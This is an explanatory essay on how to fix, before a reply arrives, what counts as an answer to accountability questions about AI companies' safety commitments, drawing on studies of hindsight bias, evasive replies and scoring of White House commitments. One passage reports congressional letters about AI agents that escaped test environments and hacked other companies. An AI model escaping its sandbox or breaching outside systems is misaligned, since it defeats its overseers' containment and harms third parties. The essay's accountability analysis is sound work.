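# How to set in advance what counts as an answer to an AI accountability question

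## Why the standard should be set before the answer arrives

An *accountability question* is a question to an organisation about whether it did what it said it would do. Companies that build advanced AI systems face many of these questions. Since 2023 they have made a series of public promises about safety, most of them voluntary, and outsiders often have little but the companies' own replies to judge whether they kept them. If the asker picks the standard for judging a reply only after reading it, almost any reply can pass, or fail if the asker is determined to complain. The remedy is to write *answer criteria* before the reply arrives, stating what evidence would count as yes, as no and as no answer.

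### What the companies have promised

The best-known early list is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which the Biden administration secured from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. Two of the eight commitments were to have people inside and outside the company attack its models in search of dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*) and to publish reports on significant new models. The wording leaves a good deal open. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful" than the company's current best, so a company that releases a cheaper and slightly weaker model does not have to red-team it under the list. The companies also promised "significant attention" to biological and cyber risks, but only "where relevant". Five days after the announcement, Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent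 AI Commitments Count*, credited the companies with reasonably detailed statements of intent but called the commitments "vague or incomplete" on accountability, enforcement and timelines. Researchers have since scored companies against the list.

A second set followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with sixteen organisations signing at first. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach. Other parts are weaker. The signatories should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and should explain how outsiders take part in checking their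 adherence, "if at all". But a closing note on thresholds goes further than anything in the 2023 list: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a *safety framework*, a company's policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found conditions in such policies under which the developer would halt development or deployment. It also found intentions to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which are very hard to break because they commit the developer only to exploring. Legislators have begun to refer to these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated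 those of twelve developers on 65 criteria each, but the ratings cover only what the companies committed to, not whether they did it.

Deciding in advance is already part of AI accountability, at least for companies. A 2023 UK government paper on emerging safety processes describes a practice in which companies specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are missing. Someone who writes down what will count as an answer before receiving one accepts the same discipline.

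### Who asks, and what an answer is for

At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access. The ministry's reply opened with "The agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves." Whatever followed it, that sentence is a *non-answer*, meaning a reply that leaves the question as open as before.

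*House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August 2026 pressing the two companies to explain how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Both companies sent some information, but Representative Casar, the Texas Democrat who had led the effort, said in a press release that neither reply met the standard of transparency in the original request (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Senators of both parties then sent OpenAI their own questions in September about one of the victims, the startup Hugging Face (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). These questions are more about security incidents than broken promises, but they raise the same difficulty. A third party can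 check Casar's verdict only as far as the August letters spelled out what a sufficient reply would contain.

People ask accountability questions to help them decide what to do. A legislator may be deciding whether to call a hearing, or a customer whether to sign a contract. If the company would have given the same reply had it broken its word, the reply doesn't help them decide, even if it begins with "yes".

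### One promise, ten readings

Suppose a company promises "external testing before release". After it releases a model, a journalist asks whether it kept the promise. The company says it did, because a contractor tested the model for two days.

Whether the company kept its promise depends on what the words mean. A contractor whom the company pays and directs might or might not count as external, and two days of work might or might not count as testing. It also matters whether the contractor had the version that the public got or an earlier one. "Release" might mean the general launch or a limited preview some weeks before, and "before" might mean that the testers had finished or only that they had started. Five such choices with two options each give 32 possible readings of a four-word promise. If the company chooses the readings that suit it once the facts are out, it is *reframing*, which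 means changing the meaning of a commitment or question afterwards so that the conduct fits. This need not be dishonest. The employee who drafts the reply knows what the company did and finds a natural reading of the promise that agrees with it.

Suppose a vague promise has ten readings, and the company's ordinary conduct, meaning what it would have done without any promise, has a 30% chance of meeting each one. If the readings are independent, the chance that ordinary conduct meets at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

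"We met it" is therefore very weak evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the company made a real effort to keep the promise. A company that made the effort can always say "we met it", and one that carried on as usual can say so 97% of the time. Hearing the claim should raise the outsider's estimate only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.97), or about 51%. If the outsider instead fixes one reading of the promise beforehand, a company that carried on as usual meets it only 30% of the time, and a confirmed "yes" raises the estimate to about 77%. This assumes that a company that made the effort was aiming at the same reading, which is a good reason to let companies see the criteria early.

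Real readings are seldom independent. A company that gives an outside institute six weeks with the final model satisfies most of them at once, and a company that tests nothing satisfies none. Correlation of this kind brings the 97% down, by an amount that depends on its form:

| How the ten readings hang together | Chance that ordinary conduct meets at least one | Outsider's belief after "we met it", from 50% |
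|---|---|---|
| All ten stand or fall together | 30% | 77% |
| Three independent bundles, each standing or falling as one | 66% | 60% |
| Half of companies have a 50% chance on each reading, half a 10% chance | 83% | 55% |
| Fully independent | 97% | 51% |

In the third row, the average chance of meeting each reading is still 30%, but the readings are linked because they all depend on how careful a company is in general. Even the careless half of companies meets at least one reading about 65% of the time. If each reading is just a laxer version of the one before, the chance of meeting at least one equals the chance of meeting the laxest, which may be far above 30%. If the readings exclude one another, as when one person takes "external" to require a contract with the company and another takes it to rule one out, the chance of meeting at least one rises faster than it would if the readings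 were independent. Three exclusive readings at 30% each cover 90% of cases.

The ten and the 30% are made up, and nobody has measured such figures for actual AI commitments. But whatever the figures, being free to choose among readings never makes a "yes" harder to reach than the easiest single reading would, and it usually makes it much easier.

### Hindsight

Psychologists have given some reason to doubt that even a fair-minded asker can remember, without a written record, what would have counted as an answer. In 1972 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students at two Israeli universities estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's coming trip to China or of his trip to the Soviet Union, such as that he would meet Mao at least once or that the two superpowers would agree on a joint space programme. After the trips they asked the students, without warning,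 to recall and write down their original probabilities, and then to mark which events they thought had happened.

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) found that about three-quarters of students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they now believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. In lines fitted to the typical answers, an original estimate of 50% was remembered as a little over 72% if the student believed the event had happened, and as a little over 38% if not. The effect was weaker for events that students believed had not happened. Only 57% remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they had, which is not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

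Trying to set aside a known outcome seems to help little. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes a related experiment in which people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. People who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Telling people to answer as if they did not know the outcome made little difference, and those briefed on the bias could not correct for it either.

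Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work on outcome knowledge have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. Both failures added depressive symptoms to the design and may not be independent of each other, so the size of the bias is uncertain. All of this work concerns remembered or reconstructed probabilities, but it seems reasonable to infer that people misremember their standards in the same way. Someone who vaguely expected a few weeks of outside testing, and then reads a confident account of two days with a contractor, may well recall having expected something of the sort. The case for written criteria does not depend on this inference, because the calculation about readings holds even for people with perfect memories.

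Some changes of mind are justified. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two of each have been drawn, drawing another blue ball should raise the estimated proportion of blue balls. Similarly, an asker may learn from a reply that the original standard was poor. If that standard was written down, everyone can at least see that the asker has revised it.

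### The asker can reframe too

Suppose the invented company had given a much better reply, saying that an independent institute tested the final model for six weeks and finished before the launch. The journalist now objects that real external testing would have included publishing the institute's full report. Perhaps it should have, but that is a new demand. Presenting it as the original one is reframing in the other direction, because it changes the standard so that the company's conduct no longer meets it.

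Choosing the reading after the answer arrives can also hurt the company. A conscientious company with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent readings will meet all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). In the other 65% of cases, the asker can pick a reading that the answer fails. A company that expects this has little reason to put effort into a good answer.

Askers may also change their standard without noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare after the first 200, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning them that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to stay consistent removed the effect. The same effect appeared in a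 task much closer to accountability work, in which participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became scarce, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The experiments involved long runs of quick judgments, so they apply more to people who score many companies over several years than to a journalist with one question. When Levari and colleagues instead made blue dots more common, participants became less willing to call a dot blue. By analogy, a scorer who sees companies improve may start to fail conduct that would once have passed, and a scorer who has read a year of bad replies may pass a mediocre one. With written criteria, the company can object if the scorer becomes too strict, and the public can object if the scorer becomes too lenient.

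### The procedure in outline

The order of the five steps matters because each of the first four is less useful once the asker knows what the reply contains.

1. **Word the question.** The asker turns the promise into something that a yes or a no can settle. For the invented company this might be: "Did an organisation that the company neither owns nor directs test the released version for at least ten working days, and finish before the public launch?"
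2. **Name the evidence.** Here a signed statement from the tester, with the dates and the version of the model, would do. A sentence in the company's own blog post would not.
3. **Set the verdicts and the judge.** The asker lists the possible verdicts, sets a deadline, and names the person who will decide. The list includes a *default verdict*, the one that applies if the deadline passes without sufficient evidence.
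4. **Register the criteria.** The asker puts them, with a date, where others can see them and where nobody can quietly alter them, much as scientists preregister a study before they see the data. Ideally this happens before the conduct itself is known, since an asker who has already heard about the two-day test can write criteria to fit it or to fail it.
5. **Compare.** When the reply comes, the judge sets it beside the criteria and gives the verdict that follows from them, including when the asker has come to wish for another. Under the question above, two days with a contractor is a no.

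## Forms of non-answer and how often they go unnoticed

A company that would rather not answer yes or no can reply in several other ways. Most look cooperative, and few involve an outright lie. An asker who knows the common forms can write answer criteria that rule them out.

### Seven forms

None of the replies in this table settles the earlier question to the invented company: did an organisation that the company neither owns nor directs test the released version for at least ten working days, and finish before the public launch?

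| Form | Example | Its mark | Criterion that blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a nearby question | "Our safety team tested the model for three months." | One element of the question has changed, here the tester | Only tests by an organisation outside the company count |
| Reporting effort instead of result | "We have invested heavily in outside testing." | Verbs such as *invest*, *explore* and *work toward*, and no finished event | The evidence must give a start date and an end date |
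| Promising a later report | "Our next safety report will cover this." | The future tense | Only evidence that the company supplies by the deadline counts |
| Citing a policy instead of conduct | "Our framework requires outside testing of major models." | A general rule, and no particular model | The evidence must name the model and the version |
| True but misleading statement | "An independent institute tested the model for six weeks before launch." (The institute had an earlier version.) | Every word is accurate, but a detail that the question asked for is missing | The reply must confirm each element of the question separately |
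| Unexplained refusal | "We don't comment on testing arrangements." | No reason, and no offer to show the evidence to anyone | A refusal counts as no answer, however polite |
| Silence | None | The deadline passes | The default verdict applies |

A plain "no" answers the question, so it isn't on the list. An asker who treats it more harshly than a page of evasion gives companies a reason to evade.

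A company may also have a good reason to refuse. Its contract with the tester may forbid disclosure, or the test report may describe an unfixed weakness. The question is still unanswered, but if the company gives its reason, the asker can follow up, for instance by asking whether an outsider could read the report in confidence.

In 1993 the psychologists Peter Bull and Kate Mayer sorted the ways Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock avoided interviewers' questions into eleven groups, which included attacking the question, attacking the interviewer, giving half an answer and claiming to have answered already. A press office drafting a letter has little reason to attack the interviewer, but half-answers are common in such letters too. The sociologist Steven Clayman observed in 2001 that a reply in a news interview can fall short of the question or go beyond it into matters the interviewer never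 raised. A speaker can hide a change of subject by repeating a few words from the question. Company letters often go well beyond the question, and their length makes it harder to notice that a particular sentence is missing.

### What listeners notice

*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) tested how well people notice when a speaker answers a different question from the one asked. In the first of its four experiments, 333 people watched a four-minute mock political debate online. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version, but the moderator had asked him about health care for some viewers and about illegal drug use for others. Afterwards, viewers had to pick, from four options, the question he had been asked.

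Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% picked correctly when the answer fitted the question, but only 39% did when the speaker dodged. Viewers told to attend to how they felt about the speakers scored 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Those told to watch whether the speakers answered their questions reached 69%. People who had voted in the 2008 presidential election were no better at spotting the dodge than people who hadn't.

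The 39% may overstate how many viewers remembered the question, because some will have guessed right. If everyone who didn't remember it guessed evenly among the four options, only about 19% remembered it ((0.39 − 0.25) / 0.75). The guesses were probably uneven, since many viewers believed that the moderator had asked about health care, so the true figure lies between 19% and 39%. Viewers also needed to do more than remember the question to notice that the answer didn't fit it.

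Recall of the question varied across the other experiments. With the same dodge, 54% of listeners recalled the question in a laboratory study that used audio, and 67% did in another online study. Recall and ratings also depended on how far the answer was from the question. When the moderator asked about the War on Terror and the speaker talked about health care, 70% of the laboratory listeners recalled the question, and they rated him 2.75 on a six-point scale of trust, liking, honesty and ability. The speaker who dodged the drugs question by moving to a closely related subject got 3.28, statistically indistinguishable from the 3.46 for answering the question asked.

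Rogers and Norton also had the speaker answer the right question with pauses and "um"s. Viewers rated him 2.78, compared with 3.24 for a fluent answer to the wrong question. This is discouraging for any company whose honest answer is awkward and incomplete.

The most useful result came from the last experiment, in which 288 people watched the debate and some could read the question on the screen while the speaker talked. Displaying the question raised recall of it from 39% to 88% among those who saw the dodge. Rogers and Norton warn that the captions television networks use are often as vague as "the economy". Such a caption might even help a dodger, because an answer to a related question fits it just as well.

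The percentages don't carry over directly to written replies, because a reader can go back to the question and these viewers couldn't. But most people see a company's reply quoted in a news story, where the question may have been cut to a phrase or left out. Whoever publishes the reply should therefore print the exact question above it. For the invented company, that means the whole sentence, including the ten working days, because "external testing" would be another vague caption.

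### True statements that mislead

Putting the question on the screen helps people notice a change of subject. It helps less when a reply stays on the subject but actively uses true statements to mislead. Rogers, Norton and three co-authors studied this tactic, which they call *paltering*, in *Artful Paltering* (2017). It differs from a lie, which requires a false statement, and from an omission, in which the speaker merely keeps quiet.

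Their two pilot studies and six experiments dealt mainly with negotiation, where paltering was common and many negotiators preferred it to lying. Negotiators who paltered tended to defend themselves by pointing out that they had told the truth, but their counterparts felt deceived. Palterers could expect to gain more than candid negotiators, but they also ran a higher risk of ending with no deal and a damaged reputation.

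People judged a misleading truth more harshly when it came in reply to a direct question than when the speaker had volunteered it, which is a reason for accountability questions to ask about each element separately. If the asker has only asked whether outsiders tested the model, the company can comfortably reply with the sentence about the six-week test. If the asker has also asked which version the institute had, the company must name the version, refuse, or lie. A refusal is easy to see, and a lie is much riskier for the company than an omission. However, negotiators deal with each other privately and often only once, so the damage to a large company's reputation may be quite different.

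### How often executives decline to answer

The best large-scale figures on companies' replies come from earnings calls, where a listed company's executives present its results and then take questions, mostly from analysts. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019) examined about two million question-and-answer pairs from American companies' calls between 2002 and 2015 in *Non-answers during conference calls*, a working paper later published in a journal.

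Two online workers read each of 1,796 randomly chosen responses and marked any non-answers, and research assistants settled the disagreements. The researchers then wrote search patterns by hand to catch the phrases the workers had marked. They sorted the phrases into refusals ("we do not disclose these numbers"), claims of inability ("I do not know") and offers to talk after the call. They tuned the patterns on 1,296 of the responses and then tested them on the remaining 500.

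By this measure, about 11% of questions got a non-answer, an average of three to four per call. The rate was stable over the years and similar across industries. Refusals were the most common, at 8.2% of responses, followed by claims of inability at 3.6%. Offers to talk later were only 0.2%, probably because American rules discourage companies from giving information to selected investors.

The 11% figure is rough. The accuracy figures that Gow and colleagues report for the 500 test responses imply that readers found 71 non-answers and that the patterns flagged 95 responses, 56 of them correctly. So the patterns missed 15 real non-answers and raised 39 false alarms. One kind of false alarm was an executive saying "I don't know if you want to provide any additional color" to a colleague. Because false alarms outnumbered misses, the method probably overcounts explicit non-answers.

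It also misses evasion that contains no telltale phrase. Asked about the company's high software prices in Australia, Adobe's chief executive kept talking about the importance of another product. *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) recounts a similar case from January 2021, when a journalist asked a Delta Air Lines finance chief how many passengers the airline had banned in the previous week for ignoring its mask rule. His reply, "Not a huge number, but a number," contains no words of refusal.

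The journal version of *Non-answers during conference calls* found that executives were more likely to give non-answers when a question was negative in tone, was complex or uncertain, or asked for greater detail. Questions about performance also drew more non-answers, though less so when the news was good. Questions about broken promises may therefore be hard to get answered, because they are about performance, are often unwelcome, and need detail to be useful. The asker can at least avoid a hostile tone and split a four-part question into four separate ones. The findings are correlations, and analysts may save their sharpest questions for executives who would have been evasive anyway.

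Executives' own interests also seem to affect whether they answer. In the working paper, questions that named products or organisations were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to go unanswered than others on the same call, and the gap was somewhat larger where competition was strong. Some of those refusals presumably protected trade secrets. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, financially distressed companies gave fewer non-answers, which suggests that executives are more forthcoming when they need the listeners' money.

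### Software that sorts replies

Language models can process meaning, so they might catch what the search patterns miss. In CLARITY, one of the SemEval-2026 language-processing contests, teams were asked to build systems that classify evasive replies. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the data as 3,756 question-answer pairs from White House interviews between 2006 and 2023. The organisers split multi-part questions before labelling, so each label applies to a single question.

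Each reply gets one of three clarity labels: *clear reply*, *clear non-reply* or *ambivalent*, meaning it allows more than one interpretation. These three divide into nine more specific labels. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists five for ambivalent replies (implicit, general, dodging, deflection and half-answer) and three for clear non-replies (declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification). The ninth is for explicit answers.

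*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 31% of replies in the training data were clear, 10% were clear non-replies and 59% were ambivalent. The 10% is close to the 11% on earnings calls, though this may be a coincidence, since presidents and finance chiefs face different questions and the definitions differ. But if company replies are at all like presidential ones, most non-answers are among the ambivalent replies, where simple phrase-matching can't detect them. Not all of the 59% are evasions, because an implicit answer can still be an answer, but dodging alone accounted for 21% of all replies.

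The contest gave each team an F1 score, which combines how many cases of a class a system finds with how many of its labels for that class are right. It averaged the scores so that rare classes counted as much as common ones, and a perfect system would score 1. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a group of language models working together that scored 0.80 on the three clarity classes and 0.59 on the nine finer labels. The 0.80 is a strong result for the contest, where the Duluth system placed eighth of 40 teams with 0.76. The 0.59 probably understates what the models could do, because the CLaC team ran out of time and reused the set-up that had worked best for clarity. But the scoring was lenient, because a system earned credit for matching any of the labels when human annotators had labelled a test reply differently.

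The annotators disagreed a good deal, scoring 0.64 for the three classes and 0.48 for the nine on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* reports that its system mostly confused ambivalent replies with clear ones, as the annotators had. A newer model may well score higher, but it can't settle which label is right when careful readers disagree.

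This suggests using software to sort companies' replies and flag passages, and leaving a person to judge whether they answer the question. It also means the seven forms are more useful for writing criteria than for labelling replies afterwards, since two people may disagree about whether a sentence is a dodge or a half-answer but readily agree that it contains no end date.

### What AI companies wrote to the Brennan Center

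In February 2024 in Munich, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord with eight commitments against deceptive AI content in elections, such as assessing their models for election risks and being transparent with the public. Ten months later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked all of them how they had done on these commitments. Twelve responded, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

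The center has published the correspondence, which opens with its exchange with Amazon (2025). In its email, the center asked each company for a statement on "the specific actions your company has taken" to align with the commitments. It asked companies that had also signed the White House's 2023 list to cover those commitments too, preferably one by one. The deadline was "Monday, January 16th", but 16 January 2025 was a Thursday, and four companies wrote back to ask which day the center meant. Several companies had extra time, and Amazon answered on 28 January.

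The email asked companies for their actions without explaining what would count as keeping a commitment. This made some non-answers easy, because nearly every company has some actions to list. OpenAI sent a very long reply, apologised for the length, and noted that several of the efforts in it "extend beyond the specific scope of the commitments", openly giving what Clayman describes as a reply that goes beyond the question.

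The first White House commitment was to both internal and external red-teaming. Amazon described extensive in-house testing of its Nova models and added that it had "worked with other companies to develop red-teaming methods". An outside company can help develop a method without ever trying it on the model, so this doesn't establish that any external testing took place, though a hurried reader will assume it did. Inflection wrote that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams", which is an effort towards external testing and not the testing it had committed to. OpenAI began with a policy, its Preparedness Framework, but then reported what had been done. It said that more than 70 external experts had helped to assess the risks of GPT-4o, and that two named organisations, METR and Apollo Research, had helped to assess its advanced models. This is much closer to an answer, but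 to meet the criteria for the invented company it would still need the dates of the tests and the versions of the models.

Inflection also gave one of the clearest answers in the correspondence, and one that anyone can act on. On the commitment to mark AI-generated content, it wrote that it did not yet have a formal watermarking system.

LG AI Research replied to the Brennan Center by promising a later report. It described its free courses and its research on detecting AI-generated images, then referred the center to an accountability report due in early February, after the deadline. The Brennan Center (2025) rated the reply as not meeting the transparency commitment because the report was not yet out.

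TikTok's letter contains a true statement that can mislead, whether or not anyone meant it to. The company wrote that its investment in detecting and labelling AI content had paid off. As evidence, it said that of the videos it removed in the third quarter of 2024 for breaking its integrity and authenticity rules, it had found over 97% before anyone reported them. Those rules cover more than AI-generated videos, and the percentage leaves out every video that TikTok never removed. If users had posted 10,000 deceptive videos and TikTok had removed only 100, finding 97 of those before anyone reported them, the figure would still be 97%. A criterion requiring the share of deceptive AI videos removed, with an estimate of the number missed, would have excluded this figure. The center listed it among TikTok's evidence on detection and rated that commitment as met.

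Adobe, Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Snap sent the center nothing, although all five had answered a letter from Senator Mark Warner on the same accord in May 2024.

The Brennan Center did not check any of the claims. According to its method appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it assumed good faith and rated replies by how specific they were and how much of each commitment they covered. These standards are sensible, but they allow mistakes. In its email about the accord, Google mostly referred the center to a progress update from the previous autumn. The center had rated that update "partially met" on educating the public because it gave no specifics about Google's media literacy work. When Google cited the same update in its email, the center rated the same commitment "met".

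## Wording a commitment as a question that can be decided

The Brennan Center asked companies what they had done, and those that replied mostly listed actions. Companies seldom write promises that can be checked with a yes-or-no question, so an asker who wants a yes or a no has to reword the promise first. This mostly means finding the ambiguous words and choosing one meaning for each.

### The parts of the question

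The asker has seven parts to fix: the actor, the action, the object, the *trigger* (the event or measurement that brings a conditional promise into force), the threshold, the deadline and the comparison point. After that, the asker spells out what every "and", "or" and "unless" requires. For the invented company's promise of "external testing before release", the result might look like this:

| Part | What the asker has to fix | For the invented company |
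|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who has to do it | An organisation that the company neither owns nor directs |
| Action | What they have to do | Test for the risks named in the company's own safety framework |
| Object | What they have to do it to | The version that the public gets |
| Trigger | What brings the promise into force | The launch of any new model |
| Threshold | How much is enough | Ten working days |
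| Deadline | By when | Before the public can use the model |
| Comparison point | Compared with what | None, unless the promise covers only models "more powerful" than some other |
| "And", "or", "unless" | Which parts must hold together, and what excuses a failure | All of the above must hold, with no exceptions |

The company's four words give an action, a rough actor and a rough deadline. The rest is the asker's interpretation, and the asker should say so, because a company that fails the criteria has failed to keep its promise as the asker read it. The fairest reading is usually the one an ordinary reader would have had on the day the company made the promise. If two readings were equally natural, the asker can ask a separate question for each.

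It is easy to miss what a commitment compares a model against. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the White House list has used two comparison points. In July 2023 the list covered models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own previous best. If a company's new model beats its old one but trails a competitor's, the company has committed to red-teaming it only under the September wording.

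Sometimes the company decides when its commitment takes effect. The White House signatories agreed to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for audio and images from systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". The list sets no deadline for developing that system, so a company could spend ten years on it without having to mark anything. An asker can fix this by adding a date, for instance by asking whether the company's public image generator marked its output by the end of 2024.

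Commitments often contain exceptions that don't use the word "unless". The signatories promised to report their safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This means a company will publish the results unless it thinks doing so would be irresponsible. That exception may be sensible, but outsiders can't tell a company that used it from one that ran no tests. The asker can require the company to list the tests whose results it withheld, which should rarely reveal anything dangerous. Readers can also disagree about the meaning of a phrase as ordinary as "in conjunction with", as they did in a 2026 dispute over OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards.

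### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a quick test for finding unclear wording in a question. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) describes an imaginary clairvoyant who can accurately answer any question, even about the future, but has no expertise or analytical ability. A question is clear if the clairvoyant could answer it immediately, without having to ask what it means. For example, someone asking about a company's production costs in a future year would have to specify whether to include depreciation and fixed costs, and whether to use today's dollars.

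The clairvoyant's lack of expertise matters as much as their perfect knowledge. Someone who knew every fact about a company's testing but had no judgment couldn't say whether the testing was "meaningful" or "robust", so such words fail the test however much evidence the company supplies.

The question to the invented company about ten working days of outside testing looks precise, but the clairvoyant would still have several queries. Does the company direct a tester whom it pays? Does a day count if one tester spent ten minutes on the model? Is a preview for 500 customers a public launch? If the company trained the model a little more after the tests, is it still the same version? Notes under the question can deal with all of these:

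- Payment alone is not direction, but a right to edit the findings is.
- A working day is one on which the organisation's staff spent at least six hours in total testing the model.
- The public launch is the first day on which people could use the model without a personal invitation.
- Any further training makes a new version.

The notes belong beneath the question, so that the question stays short enough to print above the company's reply. The clairvoyant could always ask something more, such as what counts as a personal invitation, but it seems reasonable to stop adding notes when the remaining doubts wouldn't change the answer in any likely case.

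Forecasters use the same test because they have seen many vague predictions that could not be proved wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, observe that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and that forecasters who seem to be wrong can always say the event almost happened or will happen eventually. A company can say much the same about a promise with no deadline. Verbs can also be ambiguous, as in "Will Waymo expand to London?", an example from FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide to writing forecasting questions. For a robotaxi company, "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these events are months apart.

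Even when a question is clear, people may answer a different one. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls asking forecasters whether French or Swiss medical teams would find traces of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people with strong views answered no because they took the question to be whether Israel had killed him. The investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways. Someone who trusts a company may likewise read a question about ten days of testing as asking whether the company is responsible.

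Tetlock also warns that rigour trades off against relevance. Policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone, but a forecasting tournament can only settle narrower questions, such as the yield on Spanish bonds. His remedy is to ask a cluster of narrow questions that each bear a little on the broad one. When a member of his audience objected that China might do several of the aggressive things on such a list without becoming more aggressive overall, Tetlock agreed that the answers would not prove greater aggression and said that they only shift the odds. Similarly, a yes to the ten-day question is some evidence that an AI company takes outside testing seriously, and a yes to five such questions is better evidence.

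### Thirty questions from eight promises

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to turn AI companies' promises into narrow questions. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 *indicators*, each a yes-or-no test based on an excerpt from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, for a total of 480 decisions. They relied on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, gathering it by hand and with an AI search tool. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, agreeing about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

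The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, meeting four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. All six were also among the first seven signatories, so we can't tell from the scores whether joining the forum made any difference.

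A "no" in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a company that received one may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons not to disclose, for example, how it guards against theft by its own staff. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose because they made their promises so publicly.

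The seventh commitment shows how the splitting worked. In one sentence the companies promised five things, and the researchers made indicators out of four of them:

| Part of the promise | Companies credited, of 16 | One decision the scorers made |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Adobe described its AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence of empowering its trust and safety staff, so no |
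| Advance AI safety research | 12 | Adobe's research on fairness wasn't safety research, so no |
| Advance privacy | 10 | Amazon had published research on generating text privately, so yes |
| Protect children | 11 | Meta worked with two child-protection organisations, so yes, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation |
| Work proactively to manage the risks of AI | No indicator | |

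Splitting a commitment into parts stops a company from getting credit for the whole sentence by fulfilling one part. Meta's child-protection work doesn't count toward the part about trust and safety teams. But the table also shows how much is left to decide after the split. The clairvoyant couldn't say whether Meta protects children, because that requires weighing the partnerships against the encryption. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, which is at least a rule they could apply to every company.

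Anyone who splits a promise into separate indicators also has to preserve any "or" between its parts. In the White House text, the companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their systems, *or* to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that did only one scored 50%. Five companies had done one and three had done both, and the average for the commitment was 34%. If either option had been enough, half the companies would have scored 100% and the average would have been 50%.

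Even then, a "yes" might not mean much. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, pointed out that a bounty programme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". At the time, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The question should also name the kinds of weakness the company has to pay for.

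Splitting a promise into more indicators also gives it more weight in the total. Public reporting became seven indicators and bug bounties became two, so reporting counted three and a half times as much. If all eight commitments had counted equally, the average would have been 49% instead of 53%. The difference is small in this case, but anyone who plans to add up the answers should choose the weights before seeing the answers.

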